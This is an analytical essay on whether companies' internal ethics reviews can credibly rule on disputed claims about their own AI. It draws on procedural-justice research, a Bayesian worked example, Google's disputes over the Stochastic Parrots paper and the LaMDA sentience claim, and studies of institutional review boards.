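# Can a company's own ethics review credibly judge disputed claims about its AI systems?

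## What makes a ruling believable when the judge works for one side

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often face claims that a system is dangerous, harmful, sentient or not what its maker says it is. When the company contests such a claim, the first ruling usually comes from internal ethics review, in which people the company employs or appoints examine an ethical or safety question. In 2022, for instance, Google rejected an engineer's claim that its language model LaMDA was sentient.

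The company has the training records, test results and usage logs, so its staff know more about the system than anyone else does. It also has the most to lose from an adverse finding, which can delay a product, invite lawsuits or drive off customers. This creates a conflict of interest, which is a tie, financial or otherwise, that gives a reviewer a reason to prefer one outcome. The same combination is common outside AI. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012), an essay on public law, describes a persistent tradeoff between informed decisions and impartial ones, because people with a stake in a question have the most reason to learn about it.

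Outsiders such as regulators, customers and journalists usually cannot inspect the evidence. They have only the ruling and some facts about who made it and how.

### Advice, approval and adjudication

"Ethics review" covers advice, advance approval and adjudication. A decision-maker who asks for advice is free to ignore it. Advance approval means that a body must agree before an activity begins. The best-known example is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects and often sits inside the institution doing the research. Adjudication means deciding a dispute between parties based on evidence.

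In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that adjudication is distinctive because it assures the disputants an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair and a baseball umpire must also be impartial, he noted, but they don't owe anyone a hearing. Fuller derived the other requirements of adjudication from that assurance, including an impartial judge and a decision that can itself withstand reasoned criticism.

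A good adviser can make a poor judge, because advisers get results through private candour and the trust of management. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, observe that an internal board needs good relationships to have influence and finds an adversarial role much harder to play. Approval bodies have a different handicap. They hear from an applicant about a plan, with no complainant present and often no way to establish what happened afterwards. If someone later complains about a project it approved, the body is also reviewing its own earlier judgment. Schuett and colleagues list six jobs that a company might give an AI ethics board, including advising the directors, overseeing releases as an IRB would and receiving whistleblowers' reports. The list doesn't include settling a dispute with someone outside the company, and the closest job on it is interpreting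 the company's ethical principles in a concrete case.

Some problems are also poorly suited to a judge. Fuller calls a problem polycentric when the right answer to each part depends on the answers to the others. In his example, a will leaves paintings to two museums "in equal shares." Whichever museum gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so neither side has a clear issue to argue. Fuller leaves such problems to managers or to bargaining. Deciding when to release an AI model, with which safeguards and for which customers, looks much like dividing the paintings. Whether the model crossed a risk threshold that the company had already published is a narrower question, and two sides can argue it with evidence. Fuller warns that the difference is one of degree, and real disputes mix the two. One warning sign is a company that answers a factual complaint with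 a product decision.

### Two kinds of credibility

A ruling has evidential credibility to the extent that it should change the beliefs of an outsider who knows the reviewer's incentives. It has procedural credibility to the extent that the losing side got a hearing, was given reasons, and could appeal to someone else.

Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, gives reasons to care about both accuracy and participation. No procedure is perfectly accurate, and a nearly perfect one would cost too much. Solum calls this problem "irreducible procedural error". Some people will therefore have to live with mistaken rulings, and Solum argues that these rulings have legitimate authority over them only if they could take a meaningful part in the process. Solum also explains that bias doesn't require bad faith. People form views of the facts and rules that favour the interests they are partial to, even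 when they feel bound by the rules, so an in-house reviewer can be sincere and still favour the company.

In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler used interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts to study what people consider a fair procedure. Seven things independently shaped their judgments: whether the authorities were trying to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to present one's case, the quality of the decision, the opportunities to correct errors, and the absence of bias.

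Believing that a process is fair can make people more willing to accept its result. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of research, including a study of litigants in non-binding arbitration in American federal courts. Their sense that the process was fair predicted whether they accepted the award better than the size of the award did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). But the review also includes evidence that being heard can make a process seem fairer even when it cannot change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students received a demanding workload. One group had no say. A second group gave its views before the decision became final, and the experimenter then eased the load. A third group was invited to comment only after hearing that the decision was final. The third group rated the procedure as fairer than the first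 did, though less fair than the second did. MacCoun also describes a judge whose settlement was in danger because the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, seated her on the witness chair in an empty courtroom and let her talk, after which she agreed to the terms the lawyers had already worked out.

An employee who raises a safety concern may get several meetings and a courteous letter and come away satisfied, while outsiders have learned nothing about whether the concern was right. Conversely, a reviewer with a long record of accuracy might dismiss a complaint in one line. That would give outsiders good evidence that the complaint was wrong, even though the person who made it got a poor hearing.

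### How much a dismissal should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes evidential credibility precise. For a complaint that a reviewer has dismissed:

P(true | dismissed) = P(dismissed | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(dismissed | true) × P(true) + P(dismissed | false) × P(false)]

The vertical bar means "given that". P(true) is the prior, the probability the outsider gave the complaint before hearing the ruling.

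In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 complaints are true. A reviewer with no stake in the outcome dismisses 20% of the true complaints and 90% of the false ones, so 60 of the 690 complaints it dismisses are true. An outsider who learns of a dismissal should lower the probability that the complaint is true from 30% to about 9%. A reviewer with a stake dismisses 80% of the true complaints and 95% of the false ones, so 240 of the 905 complaints it dismisses are true, and the probability falls only to about 27%.

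| Invented example, prior 30% | Disinterested reviewer | Interested reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true complaints dismissed | 20% | 80% |
| Share of false complaints dismissed | 90% | 95% |
| Probability of truth after a dismissal | about 9% | about 27% |
| Probability of truth after the reviewer upholds the complaint | about 77% | about 63% |

Most of the interested reviewer's dismissals are correct: 665 of the 905, or 73%. But the outsider already thought it 70% likely that the complaint was false, so the ruling added only three points. A ruling can be correct and honestly reached and still give outsiders almost no reason to believe it. How much it should change their estimate depends on the gap between the rates at which the reviewer dismisses false and true complaints. A reviewer who dismissed every complaint would be right 70% of the time in this example, but outsiders would learn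 nothing from the rulings.

The interested reviewer upholds 60 true complaints and 35 false ones, so when it upholds a complaint, the probability that the complaint is true rises to about 63%. The reviewer is four times as likely to uphold a true complaint as a false one, but only about 1.2 times as likely to dismiss a false complaint as a true one. A finding against the reviewer's interest is therefore stronger evidence than a finding in its favour. The reviewer's incentive is enough to explain a favourable ruling but not an adverse one, which most likely happened because the evidence was strong.

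People do seem to discount a source's support for its own side. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections and found that an endorsement moved voters less when the paper leaned toward the candidate's party than when it was neutral or leaned the other way. The effects were small. The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) puts them at under 1 percent of voter preference for expected endorsements and up to 3 percent for surprising ones. An endorsement is advice on how to vote, not a finding of fact, so the study is better evidence for the general tendency than for any particular discount on an AI company's rulings about itself.

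Rulings against the company also need scrutiny. In the table, a complaint is 63% likely to be true if the interested reviewer upholds it, compared with 77% if the disinterested reviewer does. The interested reviewer is four times as likely to uphold a true complaint as a false one (20% against 5%), while the disinterested reviewer is eight times as likely (80% against 10%). If the interested reviewer upheld only 1% of false complaints, the 63% would rise to 90%. The strength of an adverse ruling therefore depends heavily on how rarely the company would concede a fault it did not have. Companies sometimes have reasons to do this. Admitting a small failing can draw attention away from a large one, and calling a model dangerous can advertise how capable it is, so an outsider has to ask whether the finding actually harmed the company.

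### The old rule and its exceptions

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* holds that no one should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule traces it to the Justinian Code and, in English law, to Bonham's Case of 1610. In that case, a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison doctors who practised without its licence, and Chief Justice Coke objected that its censors were "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. Thomas Hobbes gave two justifications for the maxim, which correspond to the two kinds of credibility. The first is that people act for their own benefit, so an interested arbitrator is unreliable. Hobbes called the prospect of gain "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe". The second is that even if the arbitrator were perfectly fit, fairness would entitle the other side to judge too.

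Vermeule thinks the maxim is a half-truth and lists many exceptions, including necessity. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal district judges had sued over laws that blocked their pay rises in four successive years. Every federal judge had a financial stake, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that an interested judge must sit when no one else can hear the case. It then ruled for the judges on two of the years and against them on the other two. By the arithmetic above, the rulings against the judges' own pay are more persuasive. Vermeule doubts that the necessity was real, since the courts could have declined the case. For AI companies, the exception is strongest in the first hours of an incident, when only staff can read the logs. It weakens once the company could let in an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or examines its safety claims.

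Cost can justify another exception. At local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines in the early rounds because referees for every match would be too expensive. Vermeule adds that self-serving calls become more common as a match nears its end. A company can hardly send every minor complaint to an outside tribunal, but the tennis example suggests that self-judging is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

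Expertise is the exception that companies can most fairly claim. In *Withrow v. Larkin*, the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them, declining to assume that combining the two roles must produce unconstitutional bias. Vermeule also cites independence, as when each house of Congress judges its own members' qualifications so that no rival body can control it. This exception fits AI companies poorly, since nobody relies on their autonomy to hold a government in check. The last exception is what Vermeule calls institutional energy, meaning that people with a stake may act where neutral people would not bother. For example, a company that is liable for the harm its model does has a motive to look for faults.

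Together, these exceptions make a serious case for internal review. Schuett and colleagues note that an internal board gets information more easily and understands how the company works, whereas an outside board depends on what the company chooses to share, and the company can delay material or bury the important part in a long document. Insiders can also start the same day and handle details that would be harmful to publish, such as an unpatched security flaw or a way to make a weapon. And they work close to the people who can withdraw or repair the model, while no outside critic can do either.

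These are all good reasons to have internal review and to let it go first, but most have little bearing on whether an outsider should believe the result. Speed and confidentiality don't improve the figures in the table, and confidentiality makes them harder to find out. Access and expertise reduce honest mistakes, but they don't change the reviewer's interest in the outcome.

### Six features for comparing reviewers

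Removing the interested judge is only one remedy. Vermeule also points to substitute protections, which leave the decision with the same judge but make self-dealing harder. For example, either house of Congress needs a two-thirds vote to expel a member. Six such safeguards are useful for a company's ethics review. Schuett and colleagues discuss the first five as design choices for AI ethics boards, and the sixth corresponds to the error correction that mattered to the Chicago residents Tyler studied.

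| Feature | What an outsider should ask | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who picks the reviewers, and who can remove them? | The company replaces critics with friends over time |
| Payment | Who pays, and can the payer stop? | The company uses money as leverage; funding several years ahead weakens the lever |
| Access | What may the reviewer see without the company's selection? | An honest reviewer reasons well from slanted evidence |
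| Force | Does the ruling bind the company? | The company adopts favourable rulings and ignores the rest |
| Publication | Who decides what outsiders read? | Adverse findings shrink or vanish |
| Appeal | Who hears the losing side next? | The same people confirm their own decision |

The first three features and publication mainly affect evidential credibility, while appeal mainly affects procedural credibility. Force is a little different, because making a biased ruling binding does not make it less biased. Binding force is also limited. Schuett and colleagues point out that an outside board gets its power from a contract, so the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach.

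Publication deserves particular suspicion because control over it can spoil the work of even a reviewer with no conflict of interest. A company may hold a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report, or a publication veto, the power to stop the report from appearing. With the same invented numbers, suppose the company commissions three disinterested reviews whose errors are independent, and publishes a single dismissal if it gets at least one. The chance of getting at least one dismissal is 49% for a true complaint and nearly 100% for a false one. An outsider who knows about all three reviews, but not how the other two came out, should put the probability that the complaint is true at about 17%, while one who thinks there was only one review will put it at 9%.

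## Google's rulings on its own language models, 2020 and 2022

Companies also control what their own researchers publish. Google requires its researchers to clear a paper internally before submitting it to a journal or conference. In November 2020 a Google executive ordered staff to withdraw a paper or take their names off it. The paper was about the risks of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and both had left the company by the end of February 2021. In 2022 Google rejected engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that its language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel, and then dismissed him. Google handled the two disputes in much the same way, although most outside experts agreed with it about LaMDA, while thousands of its employees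 and outside researchers protested against its treatment of Gebru.

### What the paper claimed

Gebru began the paper in September 2020 with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) describes the paper as a survey of earlier studies with no new experiments. One academic who saw it considered it "middle of the road."

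The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes four main arguments. First, training large models uses a lot of energy. The paper cites an estimate that training one model with neural architecture search, an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Second, text from the internet overrepresents dominant groups, and the collections are too big to document properly. Third, pursuing higher test scores draws effort away from research that might produce real language understanding. Fourth, people instinctively look for a speaker's meaning behind fluent text, so they may mistake a model's output for the words of someone who means them. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, without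 reference to meaning.

Google had a commercial stake in the dispute because its own language model, BERT, helped run its search engine. The paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times.

### An order from unnamed reviewers

The paper had already passed internal review. In a letter that VentureBeat (2020) quoted, Gebru's colleagues said that her manager, Samy Bengio, and a subject expert had approved it, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. Megan Kacholia, an executive senior to Bengio, then called Gebru to a last-minute video meeting. Gebru recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others at Google had found the work unacceptable, and gave her a week to retract it or remove her name and those of several team members.

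Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults but told him to read it to Gebru, not send it. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document said that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. It also said that Google's own uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she might revise the paper. She titled it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know whose objections she was answering. In her next email, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she would comply. Google later told Simonite that managers had been guarded partly because they feared Gebru would spread their feedback within the company.

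Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, defended the decision in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", such as newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.

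Missing research was an unusual complaint for internal reviewers to make. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Le Roux and notes that the draft had 128 references, including some to the kinds of work Dean said were missing.

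On energy, though, Google had a point. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Two months later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) calculated that the estimate for architecture search was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and that its emissions figure was 88 times too high for an efficient one like Google. Researchers also usually run such a search once for a whole class of problems, not every time they train a model.

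Dean was one of that paper's authors, so this was another case of Google judging a claim about itself. But the paper's appendices set out its calculations, so outside critics can check them for mistakes, which they couldn't do with the document that Bengio had to read aloud. The correction affects one estimate in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which took the figure from an earlier published study. Its authors could have fixed the estimate, since the final version wasn't due for more than a month. The conference's reviewers accepted "Stochastic Parrots".

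### How an argument about a paper became one about conduct

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after making sure her team was stable. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices." The next day Kacholia turned down the offer and ended her employment early, citing parts of her email to the list as behaviour unfit for a Google manager. Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Gebru says Google fired her, although she later clarified that nobody had explicitly told her she was fired, according to SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.

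Mitchell then wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she believed showed discrimination against Gebru. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on February 19 for what it called multiple violations of its conduct and security policies, including taking confidential documents. VentureBeat reported that the dismissal came hours after Dean apologised to staff over Gebru's exit and the company announced changes to its diversity policies.

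In a memo covered in The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised an internal review of Gebru's departure. When it ended, Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity," but the ruling on the paper stood. The published version lists one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Mitchell said that the company had ordered her name removed.

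### What Google changed in its research review

Other Google papers besides Gebru's also met resistance. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed that in 2020 Google had added a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. The review covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. It isn't known whether Gebru's paper went through this review, but other papers show what company reviewers wanted. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, like the one YouTube uses, to "take great care to strike a positive tone." Their draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version says instead that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content."

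Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote a paper showing that language models can leak their training data, complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had required wording changes, such as replacing "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". The lawyers also had the authors delete references to Google's technology. Google told Reuters, whose report BusinessLIVE carried, that it was correcting legal terms, not controlling the tone. That may explain removing a word like "breach", but it is a poor explanation for changing "dangers" to "risks".

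If Google softens or stops some unfavourable papers, outsiders who read only the published ones will think better of its products than the research warrants.

After the protests, Google's research managers tested a questionnaire to help scientists assess a project's risk and navigate review. They said most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" rules were confusing and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify them. A source at Google told Simonite that future work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from in-house lawyers and product teams. Researchers may find the new system more predictable, but it gives a more regular say to product teams, which have the most to lose from a critical paper. The reported changes did not include an outside reviewer or a way to appeal.

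### Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. After it started producing text about its rights and personhood, he wrote an internal report. The report, as quoted in Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*, was more cautious than the headlines. On whether LaMDA was sentient, Lemoine wrote that "we can't answer that question definitively at this point" but that it should be taken seriously. He also shared about 20 pages of conversation with the model.

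Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim that LaMDA was sentient and rejected it. Google's spokesperson said a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed the concerns under the company's AI Principles. BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022) quotes the spokesperson as saying there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)."

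Agüera y Arcas was not an obviously hostile judge. That same month he had written in the Economist that, when using LaMDA, he "increasingly felt like I was talking to something intelligent," according to ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient*. But he was a senior executive at Google, which planned to build LaMDA into its search engine and voice assistant.

Lemoine's evidence was weak. He had assembled the published transcript from several conversations and edited some of his own questions. In one question, he told LaMDA he was assuming it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A Google spokeswoman said the model tends to go along with leading questions. LaMDA had learned from 1.56 trillion words of text, in which many people describe their feelings, so it could produce such answers whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine, a Google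 engineer, seemed to have taken them as evidence of feelings, a mistake Bender and Gebru had warned about in the paper that Google's reviewers found too bleak.

Google gave two further reasons for confidence, both weaker than they sound. Its spokesperson said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had used LaMDA and that the company knew of no one else making such claims, according to Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*. But most of those people were presumably not investigating sentience, and any with private doubts may have kept quiet after seeing what happened to Gebru and Mitchell. Google also said that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews. Prater (2022), in *Google’s AI chatbot*, gives that number without saying what the reviews covered. A model could pass 11 reviews on subjects such as privacy and hate speech without anyone asking whether it can feel.

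In June 2022 Google placed Lemoine on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, and it dismissed him that summer. According to Bove (2023), Google's stated reason for the dismissal was that he had violated its confidentiality policy by publishing the transcripts. A company may enforce such a rule whether or not the employee is right, so the dismissal doesn't show whether his claims about LaMDA were true. But the transcripts were also Lemoine's evidence, and he could not show them to an outside expert without breaking the rule.

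### The two rulings compared

| Feature | The paper, 2020 | LaMDA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Google executives, after consulting people they would not name | A vice president and the head of Responsible Innovation |
| Payment | Google paid the reviewers and several of the authors | Google paid the reviewers and Lemoine |
| Access | The reviewers had the draft and inside knowledge of Google's products | The reviewers had the model; outsiders had an edited transcript |
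| Force | Binding on staff, but the paper still appeared | Google treated the matter as closed |
| Publication | A summary in Dean's email, but not the document itself | A brief statement of the conclusion |
| Appeal | Gebru's written reply went to the executive who had given the order | No appeal outside management |

Access to the system is the best argument for internal review, but Google gained little credibility from it. Its reviewers could have described tests that no outsider was able to run, but they said only that there was "lots of evidence" against sentience. The statement gave no criteria for sentience, so nobody could tell what evidence would have led Google to the opposite conclusion. Google also had no outside panel to consult, because it had dissolved its external advisory council in 2019, shortly after announcing it.

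Outsiders who agreed with Google mostly had other reasons. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. If an outsider had started with a 1% probability that LaMDA was sentient, Google's dismissal would lower that to about 0.8%, using the invented error rates given earlier for an interested reviewer. A disinterested reviewer's dismissal would lower it to about 0.2%. Google's ruling would therefore add little to the confidence the outsider already had that Lemoine was wrong.

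### Does an implausible claim deserve a process?

Google's defenders could reply that this asks too much. A large company hears many odd claims from its staff and can't convene a panel of philosophers for each one. It doesn't need a hearing to reject a claim that nearly every expert thinks is false.

That is a good argument against a long hearing, but not against giving reasons, which can be brief. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu needed only a short article, *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, to explain why LaMDA was almost certainly not conscious. They relied on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese convinces people outside the room that he understands it by following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. In their view, LaMDA likewise produces suitable symbols without understanding them.

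Philosophers have disputed Searle's argument for decades. If it is sound, it seems to rule out consciousness in any computer program, however advanced, yet Curtis and Savulescu allow that a conscious robot is possible. Because readers can see and debate that tension, the two philosophers gave the public more to examine than Google did, even though Google had built LaMDA and they had no special access to it.

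The claim was also less outlandish than the ridicule suggested. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, had tweeted that the large neural networks of the time might be "slightly conscious." He offered no proof, and the tweet is hardly evidence that LaMDA was sentient, but it was a sign that Google would face the question again with more capable models. Criteria written for LaMDA would have been useful then, and people would have been more willing to trust them because Google had chosen them before a hard case arose.

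### How outsiders examine such claims now

Researchers have since published criteria of that kind. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues worked out what a machine would need to be conscious under each of several scientific theories. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when a limited-capacity "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised processes, so an assessor can look for such a workspace in a system's design. The paper lists 14 such indicators, and a system that meets more of them is a more serious candidate for consciousness.

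This approach largely avoids the trouble with Lemoine's transcript. A model trained on text about feelings can imitate descriptions of them, but its design doesn't depend on what it is asked. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that met the indicators. They were mainly academics writing a general study, not ruling on a complaint for a company.

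Their list can't settle whether a given system is conscious. It rests on the assumption that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. The theories behind it also compete, so a system might do well on one and badly on another, and no agreed score separates conscious systems from the rest. Still, someone who disagrees with a verdict can point to the indicator or theory they reject, whereas Lemoine had nothing comparable to dispute.

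Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the AI company Anthropic went further and had the model assessed by Eleos AI, an outside nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Eleos interviewed the model, and Anthropic included the findings in its published report on the release. The Eleos team, led by Long, the co-author of the indicator list, found that the model's statements about its own consciousness changed with how the interviewer framed the conversation.

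Anthropic chose the assessor and controlled its access, so the assessment was much less independent than a court's would be. Like Lemoine, Eleos relied on conversations with the model, and it warned that a model's reports about itself are not enough to establish whether it has experiences. But Eleos varied its questions to test whether the answers stayed consistent, which was the most important check missing from Lemoine's transcript.

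## Research review boards: what decades of in-house ethics review show

Google wrote its own rules for reviewing the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Lemoine's claim. American universities and hospitals also review their own research on human subjects, but they have done so under federal rules for half a century. Researchers and government auditors have repeatedly checked how well that system works.

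The U.S. system of research review boards grew out of a scandal. In 1932 the U.S. Public Health Service began following hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but the study's doctors didn't offer it to the men, and the study continued until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. Two years later Congress required institutions that wanted federal health money for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB). In 2021 about 2,300 boards were reviewing federally regulated research in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Universities ran 56% of the boards.

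### From protocol to approval

A researcher sends the board a protocol (the detailed plan of the study) and the consent form for volunteers. The board needs at least five members. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at least one member's main concerns must be scientific, and at least one member's must be non-scientific. At least one member must have no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but must otherwise stay out of the review.

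If a study poses more risk than people face in daily life or at a routine medical examination, a majority of the board's members, including a non-scientist, must meet to discuss it. A single experienced member can review certain low-risk studies. The board checks that the researcher has minimized risks, will choose subjects fairly and will tell them enough to decide whether to take part. It can approve the study, require changes or reject it. After approval, the researcher must clear any changes with the board and report unexpected problems, and the board reviews the riskier studies again at least once a year.

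The board must have an outside member, but that member doesn't have to be present when it votes. The conflict rule leaves a larger gap because it covers members but not the institution. A professor with shares in the company sponsoring a trial must step aside, yet colleagues with no shares may vote on the same trial even if it will bring their university money and prestige. GAO found that federal rules don't require boards to manage such organisational conflicts. An AI company that copied these rules would leave its main problem unsolved, because reviewers with no personal stake in a model may still depend on an employer that has one.

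### A veto that works in one direction

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials of an institution may block a study that its review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board hasn't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same rule to studies of drugs and medical devices. The rule makes it easier to stop a good study by mistake than to run a bad one. The first mistake is safer because it loses money and knowledge, while the second can injure people who trusted the institution.

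An AI company could apply the same rule to releases, so that executives could hold back a model the reviewers had approved but could not release one the reviewers had rejected. The reviewers would still work for the company, but executives who wanted a different answer would have to persuade or replace them, and outsiders can notice a replacement more easily than a quiet decision to ignore advice.

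The rule would not have helped Timnit Gebru, because it allows officials to block a study that has already been approved. Her paper had passed Google's internal review before an executive blocked it. A second veto protects people when the proposed activity might hurt them, but it protects the company when the activity is publishing criticism of the company.

### Members with ties to the sponsor

In 2006 the health policy researcher Eric Campbell and colleagues published a national survey of institutional review board (IRB) members that sampled 893 people at 100 academic institutions. Imaging Technology News reported that more than a third had financial ties to industry. In the previous year, 78 members (15.1%) had been presented with at least one study sponsored by a company they had ties to or by that company's competitor. About a third of the members with such conflicts said they had voted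 anyway. Campbell's group later surveyed IRB chairs, who reported no conflicted votes. The researchers concluded that many chairs "have no clue" how members with industry ties behave (Harvard Gazette, 2009).

Campbell, Vogeli and colleagues repeated the survey of board members in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015) and found some improvement. According to GAO's summary, 20% of members with conflicts did not always disclose them, down from 45% in 2005. But 32% did not always leave the room for the discussion, and 25% had voted on a study despite having a conflict, which federal rules forbid.

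The surveys can't show whether any of those votes would have gone differently without the tie. Campbell acknowledged this in 2006 and said that finding out would require going back to studies where something went wrong and tracing whether a relationship had played a part. The members were also reporting on their own conduct, so the true number of violations may be higher. In the first survey, 85.5% believed that industry ties did not improperly affect members' decisions, but that is weak reassurance if people can be biased without feeling it, as Solum argued about judges.

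Reviewers' ties to colleagues and to their institution matter, as well as money from industry. Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 board chairs, administrators and members for *Members of the Same Club* (2011) and found that some reviewers wanted to help the researchers whose work they were judging, while others were competing with them. Klitzman describes many of these conflicts as indirectly financial, because the gain or loss falls on a colleague or on the institution. Members often decided for themselves whether to step aside. Reviewers inside an AI company are in much the same position when they judge a product their colleagues built.

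### The device that didn't exist

GAO tested the system by inventing a medical device company, as Kutz told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Investigators wrote a deliberately vague protocol for a device that surgeons would implant in women to help them heal after an operation. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators also forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, then sent everything to three boards that review other organisations' research for a fee.

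One of the three boards, which ProPublica identified as Coast IRB in Colorado, asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, then approved the study unanimously. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe." The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody there checked the FDA's public database. The other two boards asked for so much more information, including the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the protocol "junk," and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing he had ever seen there. Coast admitted to "vulnerabilities" in its system and later closed.

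Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the investigators had picked boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome. They tested no university boards, so the result can't show that commercial ones are worse. It also doesn't show why Coast failed. All three boards made their money from fees, and two of them still refused approval, so carelessness explains Coast's approval at least as well as greed does.

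The two careful boards found the flaws in the protocol, but none of the three questioned the applicant's forged CV or licence.

### The same study, different verdicts

Even careful boards with no stake in a study often disagree about it. England's Health Research Authority coordinates 67 committees that review research in the National Health Service, and sometimes sends one real application to many of them. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of these exercises and another team's "mystery shopper" study, in which 12 committees reviewed a trial without knowing they were being compared.

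| Study under review | Committees | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a parent's bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable |
| Transfusion practices for premature babies (mystery shopper) | 12 | After replies from the researchers, 9 favourable and 3 unfavourable |

A provisional opinion means that the researchers must make changes or answer questions first. The committees also disagreed about what was wrong. They raised 130 different themes about the herbal medicine study, and only eight came up in more than half the committees, even though all the committees use the same template for their minutes.

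American boards also differ in how they handle the same study. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality-improvement study through the boards of 14 sites. Twelve approved it through the faster route for low-risk research, while two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent.

There is no established right decision for these studies, so the exercises can't show which committees were right. Committees normally question the researchers, but in the first two English exercises they couldn't, and doing so might have resolved some of their doubts. Some of the disagreement was also about principle. All three committees that turned down the transfusion trial objected to enrolling babies by default, with parents able to opt out, and people can reasonably differ about that.

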